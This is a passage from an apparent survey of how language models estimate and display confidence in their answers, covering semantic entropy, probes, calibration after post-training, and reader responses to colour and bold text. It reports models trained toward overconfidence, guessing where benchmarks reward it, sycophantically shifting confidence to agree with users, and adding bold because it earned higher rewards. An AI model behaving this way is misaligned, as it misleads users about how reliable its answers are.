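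Several variants try to make the method use less computation or give more stable results. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a classifier to predict the entropy from the activations behind a single answer, so it needs no extra answers after training. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that sequence probabilities can shift a lot when the model changes slightly, and adjusts the score for this. Herbold and Lemmerich distinguish methods that assign each answer to exactly one group from methods that weigh answers by how similar they are. The second approach could treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as mostly the same answer.

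### When the model repeats its mistake

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, all ten answers fall into one group and the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for ten identical right answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes this its main objection and adds that language models are prone to such repetition. Farquhar, one of the method's inventors, acknowledged the limitation in a statement by the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

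In statistical terms, the objection is also that semantic entropy leaves out one source of uncertainty, the possibility that the model itself is wrong. This would show if other models that fit the training data equally well gave different answers. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy is exactly the other source, the spread of answers from a single model. The missing part is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters, since it would take many alternative models.

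Common misconceptions are an obvious test of semantic entropy because models can pick them up from their training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied the measure to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), but the difference was too small to be of much use (AUROC 0.58). Sampling temperature also matters. *HACK* (2025) found errors that counted as certain by semantic entropy at a temperature of 1, and more of them at 0.5, where answers vary less.

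One reply is that consistent errors have a different cause and need a different tool. Farquhar and colleagues also argued that confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, must be a large share of all errors. Semantic entropy can detect only confabulations, yet it beat their trained classifier, which could in principle detect errors of every kind. This inference depends on how good the classifier was, and in the test by Li and colleagues a different classifier beat semantic entropy by a wide margin.

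Another reply is to vary the question as well as the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asks each question in several equivalent wordings that add no hints. If the model gets the original wrong but at least one rewording right, the error is a "semantic illusion". If it answers every version wrongly without expressing doubt, the error is a "confabulation", which is nearly the opposite of what the *Nature* paper means by the word. Rewording can expose an error tied to one phrasing, but an error that persists across every version still looks like knowledge, and detecting it takes evidence from outside the model's answers.

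A model can score high on consistency without answering the question. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that trained refusals have low entropy, like confident correct answers. An entropy measure would therefore rate a system that always replies "I don't know" as highly confident.

### Doubt about the claim alone

Semantic entropy requires several answers, and its basic form gives one score to the whole question, so it doesn't show a reader which claim in a biography to check. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, compute a score for each claim from a single answer. They observe that a word can be improbable because the model's probability is divided among things to mention next (such as a person's year of graduation or field of study), among synonyms, or among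 versions of the fact itself (such as different years), and that only the last is a reason to suspect an error.

Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), looks at the ten most probable words at each position. It swaps each into the claim and has an entailment model compare the result with the original. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same meaning, and one that contradicts it counts as a rival version of the same fact. The rest count as different topics and drop out of the calculation:

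CCP(word) = (probability of words with the same meaning) / (probability of words with the same meaning or a contradictory one)

For example, suppose a model has written "In 1950 she became a" and gives "mother" a probability of 0.4, "doctor" 0.3, "physician" 0.2 and "lawyer" 0.1, then samples "doctor". If the entailment model classifies "physician" as a synonym, "lawyer" as a contradiction and "mother" as another topic, CCP is (0.3 + 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.83. The token probability of 0.3 made "doctor" look doubtful mainly because the sentence could have been about her family.

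The confidence in a whole claim is the product of the CCP values of its words, with function words such as "the" set to 1. A program can then highlight claims whose confidence falls below a threshold. In a biography of Madonna, CCP flagged a claim that gave the wrong number of Grammy awards, while the plain product of token probabilities flagged a true claim.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people written by seven models in four languages. In English, judged by an automatic fact-checker, CCP had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product of token probabilities. On 100 claims checked by people, it reached 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the product and 0.72 for the fact-checker, which could consult Wikipedia. CCP is an improvement, but highlights based on a score with an AUROC of 0.66 would often mark true claims and miss false ones.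 For GPT-4 in Arabic, CCP was barely better than chance, at 0.56.

CCP adds about 3% to 8% to the computation needed to write the text, not counting the work of splitting it into claims. Fadeeva and colleagues didn't test calibration, so a CCP of 0.83 can't be read as an 83% chance of being right. Consistent errors are a problem here too, because if the model gives a wrong birth year nearly all the probability, the other years have too little to lower the score much.

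### Reading the activations

A classifier trained on a model's activations can disagree with the model's output. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that was asked "Is Sting a police officer?" and gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20. (Sting is a musician who sang in the band The Police.) A simple classifier, trained on activations from questions with known answers, gave "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct.

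Liu and colleagues compared the two sources of answers for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models, on three datasets. The percentages of correct answers for GPT-J were:

| Dataset | Model's output | Classifier | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no search questions | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exam questions | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| True and false statements | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues found few cases in which the classifier was confidently right and the model's output confidently wrong, the pattern expected if the model represents the truth internally but outputs something else. Only the true and false statements produced a significant number of such cases, and there the classifier also made many errors. More often, either the classifier or the output was unsure. The classifier's advantage came largely from better calibration, as it gave middling scores where the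 model's output was overconfident.

The classifier had also been trained on many labelled examples, and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the correct answers, its output beat the classifier by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the statements, though the classifier won by 1.7 on the search questions. The classifier's advantage may therefore come more from its training data than from knowledge hidden in the activations. Activations can still help where repeated answers don't. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while classifiers in *The Confidence Manifold* scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

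*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five families of methods for estimating confidence on eight models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. The families were trained classifiers, sequence probability, confidence stated by the model, the probability of "Yes" when asked whether a statement is true, and agreement among repeated answers. The classifiers were the most reliable, both for judging statements and for predicting whether the model would answer a question correctly. Most of the other methods were close to chance at predicting correct answers. The models answered only about 11% to 27% of the questions correctly.

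Classifiers need training data and access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models rarely provide. They also become less accurate on data unlike what they were trained on. When Mahaut and colleagues tested theirs on statements made from another dataset, the score for separating true statements from false ones (maximum 1) fell by between 0.15 and 0.31.

### Small changes that redirect an answer

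Mahaut and colleagues also reworded each statement in about eight ways. Someone who is sure that "Paris is a city in France" is true should be just as sure that "Paris is a French city" is. For many facts, the best classifier's score barely changed. For others, its standard deviation across the rewordings was as high as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that some versions scored near 1 and others near 0. Semantic entropy is measured on a single prompt, so it can't detect this instability. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question in different words could see different levels of confidence in the same fact.

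A small difference within the answer can matter just as much. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for "forking tokens", where choosing another likely token leads to a different outcome. At each token of an answer by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, they tried the likely alternatives, let the model complete the text many times from each, and counted the final answers. Asked who the British head of state is, a model that writes "The current year is 2021" then names Queen Elizabeth, while one that writes "2024" names King Charles. Some forks were at less obvious places, such as a punctuation mark or the choice between "that" and "who". In one answer about an actress, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, after which nearly all completions ended with the wrong name, Mia Sara.

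After a fork, the remaining tokens can each be highly probable. Once "2021" is in the text, "Elizabeth" is very probable, so a display that colours improbable tokens would leave the wrong name uncoloured. It might colour the year, but a reader would have to work out that the answer depends on it.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studied the point at which a model settles on an answer, using nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the wrong outputs, depending on the model, the right answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 at that point. If every new attempt reached the same point with the same probabilities, ten attempts would include the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For errors of this kind, asking again can reveal uncertainty that isn't visible in the last words of the first answer.

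## Calibration before and after post-training: GPT-4 and its successors

The token probabilities of a base model, which has only been pretrained, are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. The reward may come from people's ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check of the answer, as in much training on mathematics and programming. Research from 2022 and 2023 showed that post-training can make a model overconfident even while its answers improve.

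### Base models in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models from the AI company Anthropic that had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave each model questions with lettered options and compared the probability it assigned to each letter with how often that option was right. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

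Calibration depended heavily on the format of the questions. With lettered options each answer is a single token, so different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", don't split its probability. The model also only has to compare the given options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model was biased against that option. Giving the model twenty solved examples didn't help. Good calibration among four given answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise when all of them are wrong.

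For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model judge its own answer. A second prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "(A)", called P(True), expresses the model's confidence in the whole answer through a single token, however the answer is worded. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and the largest model's answers were right far more often when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

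Models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Each model answered every training question 30 times, and its predictor was trained on the fraction of those answers that were correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictor was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The same predictor, trained only on trivia, had an AUROC of 0.624 on school mathematics and 0.606 on a story-completion task. The probabilities it gave on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low.

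### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training, both on the same subset of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074, or from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

Post-training did not make GPT-4 worse at facts in general. According to the same report, GPT-4 improved greatly on TruthfulQA after RLHF, while the base model had been only slightly better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was also better calibrated than GPT-3.5 in at least one test. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers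 with a similar probability.

OpenAI's diagrams compare only the start and end of post-training, so they don't show which step worsened calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from different steps, measuring confidence in the meaning of answers rather than their wording. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which repairs calibration through further fine-tuning, also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

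### Why the probabilities become too high

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the difference to what each step optimises. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise −log p, which is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the true frequencies. A reward for right answers works differently. Suppose that on some type of question option A is right 70% of the time, option B is right otherwise, and the model can't tell the cases apart. If it gives A a probability of q, the two objectives are:

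Average log loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7

Average reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1

The reward pushes the model towards choosing A every time. Its confidence in A then approaches 100%, but A is still right only 70% of the time.

Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect in an RLHF version of their own model, which looked badly miscalibrated. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.95 to 0.76. Since one constant worked on all three, the training had probably sharpened the probabilities fairly consistently. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort them in ways that temperature scaling could not fix.

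Human raters may add to the problem if they prefer confident answers to hedged ones, because training on their ratings then rewards sounding confident whether or not the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to a related effect, sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. But human preferences can't fully explain overconfidence, because models also become overconfident when the reward comes from an automatic check.

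The chat format may also contribute to the miscalibration of post-trained models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested these models only in that format, so the size of its effect was unknown. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that the models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

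### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues place much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, which is never worse than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

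They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 version of the paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but 2 points is the deduction for a threshold of two thirds.) Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.75 it should answer, because the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 0.9 it should abstain, because the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

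A model that follows this rule at every threshold has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Testers can check for this by counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at different thresholds, without seeing the model's probabilities.

The argument explains why a model would answer when it should abstain, but it does not directly explain why the model's token probabilities would be wrong, since a perfectly calibrated model could still guess at every question. The researchers' proof that base models must make errors depends on the weak form of calibration that pretraining produces. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated to its training text. Reducing errors may therefore require some departure from the base model's probabilities.

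Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at about the same time. According to the website Live in the Future, it answered 57% of the questions correctly on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, the highest score until then, but had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would therefore have answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and declined about six. It would score 20 if one point were deducted for each wrong answer, and −276 if nine were.

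These figures measure how often the model guessed, not how confident it was. There is little direct evidence on the calibration of the newest models, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine technical reports they checked.

### Fifteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests of token probabilities after post-training. They gave 15 chat models, including GPT-4o and several Llama models, more than 21,000 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, and phrased each question in two ways. Chat models don't always begin with the answer, so the researchers searched each response for the letter of the chosen answer and used that token's probability.

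Most of the models gave their answers probabilities above 0.95 even where only 60% were right. More accurate models were not better calibrated, as the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.07. However, Llama 3.1 had a much lower calibration error than Llama 3.0 at similar accuracy, so miscalibration is not an inevitable result of making a chat model.

The probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and they did so better in more accurate models (r = 0.81):

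| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.602 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 |

Mixtral was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but had a much lower AUROC, so higher accuracy doesn't always come with a higher AUROC. The general result fits Zenn and Geiping's 2026 finding that probability and correctness correlated more consistently in post-trained models than in base models. Plaut and colleagues tested chat models but not base models, many of which failed to answer in the required format, so their study doesn't measure what post-training changed.

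They also tried using the probabilities to decide when a model should abstain. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. By the formula above, a calibrated model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds two thirds. Overconfident models would give too many wrong answers at that threshold, so the researchers used 20 questions with known answers to choose a threshold for each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions. GPT-4o, which had fewer errors to avoid, improved only from 59.9 to 61.4.

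### Confidence in the model's own words

Anyone can get a chatbot's stated confidence by asking for it, without access to the model's probabilities. Mahaut and colleagues describe the simplest method, a prompt such as "How confident are you that the answer is correct?", and a variant that asks for several possible answers with a confidence for each. Stated confidence is also easy for readers to understand, and a later section considers whether they use it well.

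*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two earlier findings about models' stated confidence. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their token probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models were overconfident when they stated their confidence. Both findings can be true, because chat models' token probabilities are so poorly calibrated that stated confidence can be better calibrated and still be too high. A blog post, *Are language models good at making predictions*, tested GPT-4 on forecasting questions. Events to which GPT-4 gave an 80% chance happened about 60% to 75% of the time, and those to which it gave a 20% chance happened about 35% to 40% of the time.

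A model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities because the statement is also generated text. A model might generate "Glasgow" with a probability of 0.99 and then write that it is 70% sure. The token "70" has its own probability, and nothing in the computation forces the three figures to match.

Even a model's direct statement about whether it knows an answer can conflict with the answer it gives. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but responded that it didn't know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model responded that it didn't know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer to the "Do you know" version. Training the model to respond consistently to the two kinds of question removed both conflicts.

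### The last token after long reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final answer a is then conditional on the reasoning r as well as on the prompt x. To get the model's overall probability of giving that answer, one would have to average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r), with the sum running over every possible chain of reasoning r.

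Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 12 in 60% of its attempts at a problem and to 15 in the other 40%, and that each time the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the number it has just derived. The 0.99 does not reflect the split between the two answers because, as with the forking tokens in the previous section, the uncertainty is in an earlier choice.

Damani and colleagues measured this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model was right 63.0% of the time. The probabilities of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, consistent with an average of about 0.99. Their AUROC was 0.72, so the small differences among very high probabilities still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A display that coloured only tokens below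 70% would have shown almost none of these differences. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

Sampling several complete answers accounts for the different lines of reasoning a model could have followed, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that base models are calibrated over meanings when they can predict the distribution of their own answers before they start writing. Written reasoning can prevent this, since the model may not be able to predict which answer the reasoning will produce.

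### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that overconfidence costs something. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence q between 0 and 1. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. With the Brier term alone, it could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The point for correctness removes that incentive, because such an answer earns 0 while an honest attempt earns p² on average.

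The researchers trained one version of the model with this reward and another with the usual reward for right answers only. To create doubt, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Source of the confidence score | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other datasets |
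|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Usual reward, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The usual reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time would get the same ECE (0.37) and AUROC (0.50). Calibration got worse on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed.

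The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from the trained model's written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the model to skip that analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and the responses were less than half as long.

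The model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, so their confidences added up to more than 100%. As with the 2022 predictor trained on trivia, what it had learned carried over only partly to other questions. *DiCal* (2026), which presents a method for correcting the confidence of post-trained models without retraining them, cautions that better calibration may increase trust in answers that can still be wrong.

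### What providers let others see

An interface can show only what the model's provider makes available. If the model's weights are downloadable, developers can compute every score described so far. Mahaut and colleagues note that for closed models, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers require only the model's text output. Sequence probability and scores like P(True) require token probabilities, though repeated sampling can approximate these probabilities.

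Access to closed models varies and can change. In early 2025, Plaut and colleagues could get probabilities but not logits from OpenAI for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The lack of logits matters little on multiple-choice questions if the provider returns a probability for every option, because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant. That constant cancels out when a developer rescales the options with a new temperature.

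A bigger limitation is that some models, such as o1 and o3-mini, do not provide probabilities. To display confidence for such a model, a developer has to ask it for a number, sample several answers and compare them, or have another system check the claims.

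## What readers take colour, bold and highlighting to mean

Many interfaces show a confidence score as a colour or a highlight. Readers already know such marks from textbooks, web pages and spellcheckers, so they may interpret them before or without reading a legend. Psychologists have long studied how colour affects whether people believe a statement and how highlighting affects what they learn from a text. Most of that research used short test statements or study texts rather than AI answers, so it can only suggest how people will interpret a chatbot's marks.

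### Colour and judged truth

People tend to believe statements more when they find them easy to process. Psychologists call this ease fluency, and repetition is a well-studied source of it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, of people's tendency to rate statements as truer when they see them again.

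Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether legible colours have a similar effect. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white background, either in blue or red, which were easy to read, or in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easy ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations.

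Later results are mixed. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) varied both the repetition of trivia statements and the contrast between text and background. Repetition had more influence on whether people judged a statement true, while contrast had more influence on how attractive they found it. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) found no effect of contrast on judged truth in two online experiments. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make the text easier to process. After combining their results with earlier ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast on judged truth may be less robust than researchers had thought.

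People can also learn the opposite association. In a 2007 paper, *Reversing the Truth Effect*, the psychologist Christian Unkelbach had participants judge easy statements and told them after each one whether they were right. All the true statements were in pale colours and all the false ones in strong colours. Participants then judged new statements in pale colours more likely to be true than new ones in strong colours. This suggests that users of an interface could learn what its colours mean, at least if they regularly find out which answers were right, which chatbot users often don't.

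People tend to associate green with "true" and red with "false", and in laboratory tests they respond faster to words related to truth when the words are green than when they are red. In the 1999 experiment, however, red was one of the colours that were easy to read and green was one of the hard ones, so legibility favoured red. Its results therefore don't show whether a red word in a chatbot's answer will seem more or less believable than a green one. The experiment also used whole coloured statements, whereas a confidence display may colour a single word or its background.

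### Highlighting, memory and comprehension

Research on highlighting mostly measures what readers remember and understand, not what they believe. Ponce, Mayer and Mendez reviewed 36 studies of high-school and college students, published between 1938 and 2019. According to a summary on the website of NSTA, an American association of science teachers, students who highlighted a text themselves did better on memory tests but not on comprehension tests. Only college students showed this benefit. Highlighting supplied by an instructor also helped.

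Badly chosen highlighting can make a text harder to understand. In 1997, Silvers and Kreiner reported that students understood a text less well when it contained inappropriate highlighting than when it had none. Warning students to ignore the highlighting didn't help. In later experiments, it no longer reduced comprehension when students traced the text with a finger or highlighted it themselves as they read. Students in those experiments were also poor at judging how well they had understood a badly highlighted text. In *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, Dodson, Freund and Kopak studied the kind of highlights that readers share with one another and found that irrelevant ones reduced comprehension for some readers.

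Colouring improbable tokens could have a similar effect, because a word's probability has little to do with its importance. In two answers about an essay by Italo Calvino, Berry's tool coloured 174 tokens, about a quarter of the text. A student who took the colours for ordinary highlighting would see many unimportant words marked, and the research on bad highlighting gives some reason to expect worse comprehension. This is an inference, because those experiments didn't use probability colours. Scholars who use Berry's tool also know what the colours mean.

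### Bold text in chatbot answers

Chatbots already use a lot of emphasis, mostly bold text, headings and lists. The largest body of evidence on how people respond to it comes from arenas, websites where users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When one answer used more bold than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of winning were 19% higher, after accounting for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. Accounting for length and language as well reduced this to 11%. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%.

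The association was weaker in longer conversations. In the analysis that included length and language, more bold went with 15.8% higher odds when users voted after a single prompt, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had sent two or more prompts. Perhaps users judge content more carefully after a longer exchange, but they choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The association also varied by topic. In the analysis that adjusted only for formatting, more bold went with 64% higher odds for politics, 36% for health and 15% for education, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

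These figures don't show that bold text caused the votes, because better answers may also be better organised and so contain more bold. Arena operators still adjust their rankings for formatting. LMSYS (2024), which ran the best-known arena, Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment for length, headings, bold and lists. On Compar:IA in July 2026, a similar adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. But Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting did not bring rankings into closer agreement with seven independent tests of ability. The adjustment may remove useful information about quality along with any bias.

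Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that changes the formatting but keeps the words the same. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed the bold from 200 answers and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with its original. The bold version won 89.5% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. In separate data on human votes, winning answers also tended to contain more bold and more lists, but GPT-4 typically favoured such features more strongly than people did. The experiment shows a strong bias towards bold in an AI judge, but the size of the effect on people remains unclear.

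Developers use such judgements to train chatbots, so a preference for bold can lead chatbots to use more of it. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, on pairs of better and worse answers. A reward model trained on data without any bold text scored the bold version of an answer higher 57.5% of the time. Adding examples in which the bold version was labelled better, which made up 0.7% of the data, raised this to 88%. Chatbots trained with these reward models used more bold and more lists. A chatbot may therefore put a phrase in bold because bold text earned higher rewards in training, rather than because the phrase is especially important or certain.

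Votes also measure preference rather than belief. A voter may like bold text because it makes an answer easier to scan. Still, raters don't always put accuracy first. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors could get better ratings than ones that were too short or ungrammatical.

### Highlights for checking an answer

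*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears more closely on belief. Its method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, has a model repeat the user's question with tags around the key facts, then put matching tags around those facts wherever they appear in its answer. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question. A highlight in the answer means only that the model marked the phrase as taken from the question.

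Participants with limited time had to decide whether answers were right. Highlights reduced the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and helped participants recognise right answers, but also tended to make them accept wrong ones, an error known as overreliance. Suppose a question states that a shop sold 14 apples in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and the answer gives a total of 25. A display could correctly highlight "14" and "9", since both come from the question, even though the sum is wrong. A reader might then accept the answer because the colours seem to show that it has been checked, or because they check only the highlighted numbers and skip the arithmetic.

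### GLTR: green for predictable words

Colours based on a language model's predictions are older than ChatGPT. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, presented a tool to help people recognise machine-written text. GLTR stands for "Giant Language model Test Room". Its user pastes in a text, and a language model ranks all the words that could stand at each position by how probable it finds them. The tool then colours the word that is actually there:

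| Rank of the word | Colour |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Green |
| 11 to 100 | Yellow |
| 101 to 1,000 | Red |
| Below 1,000 | Purple |

The method relies on people choosing surprising words more often than machines do. Programs that generate text usually choose among the more probable words, because very improbable ones can make a text incoherent. In a comparison of 150 machine-written and 150 human-written texts, words outside GPT-2's 100 most probable were 2.41 times as common in the human texts. A page that is almost entirely green and yellow is therefore a reason to suspect that a machine wrote it.

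Gehrmann and colleagues tested the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without colours and then five with them, and had 90 seconds to decide which were real. Each set contained two articles from the *New York Times*, two texts by GPT-2 and one by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automatic news writer. The students got a brief tutorial on the colours between the two rounds.

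The students were right 54.2% of the time without the colours and 72.3% with them. The result without colours was poor, since three of the five texts were machine-written and a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%. The improvement is substantial, but some of it may have come from practice or from the tutorial, because every student saw the coloured texts second and no comparison group did both rounds without colours. The figures are also specific to the text generators of 2019. *DeepTrust* (2022) reports that GLTR is less effective on text from models other than GPT-2 and BERT, which GLTR uses for its rankings.

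Green in GLTR means that the model ranked the word as likely, whether or not the statement is true. One example in the paper is GPT-2's continuation of an invented report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The continuation has no purple words and very few red ones, while a *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract have many more of both. Someone who took green for "true" and red for "false" would trust the unicorn story more than the newspaper article. Gehrmann and colleagues explicitly separate their task from detecting misinformation, since they study the statistics of a text and not its content.

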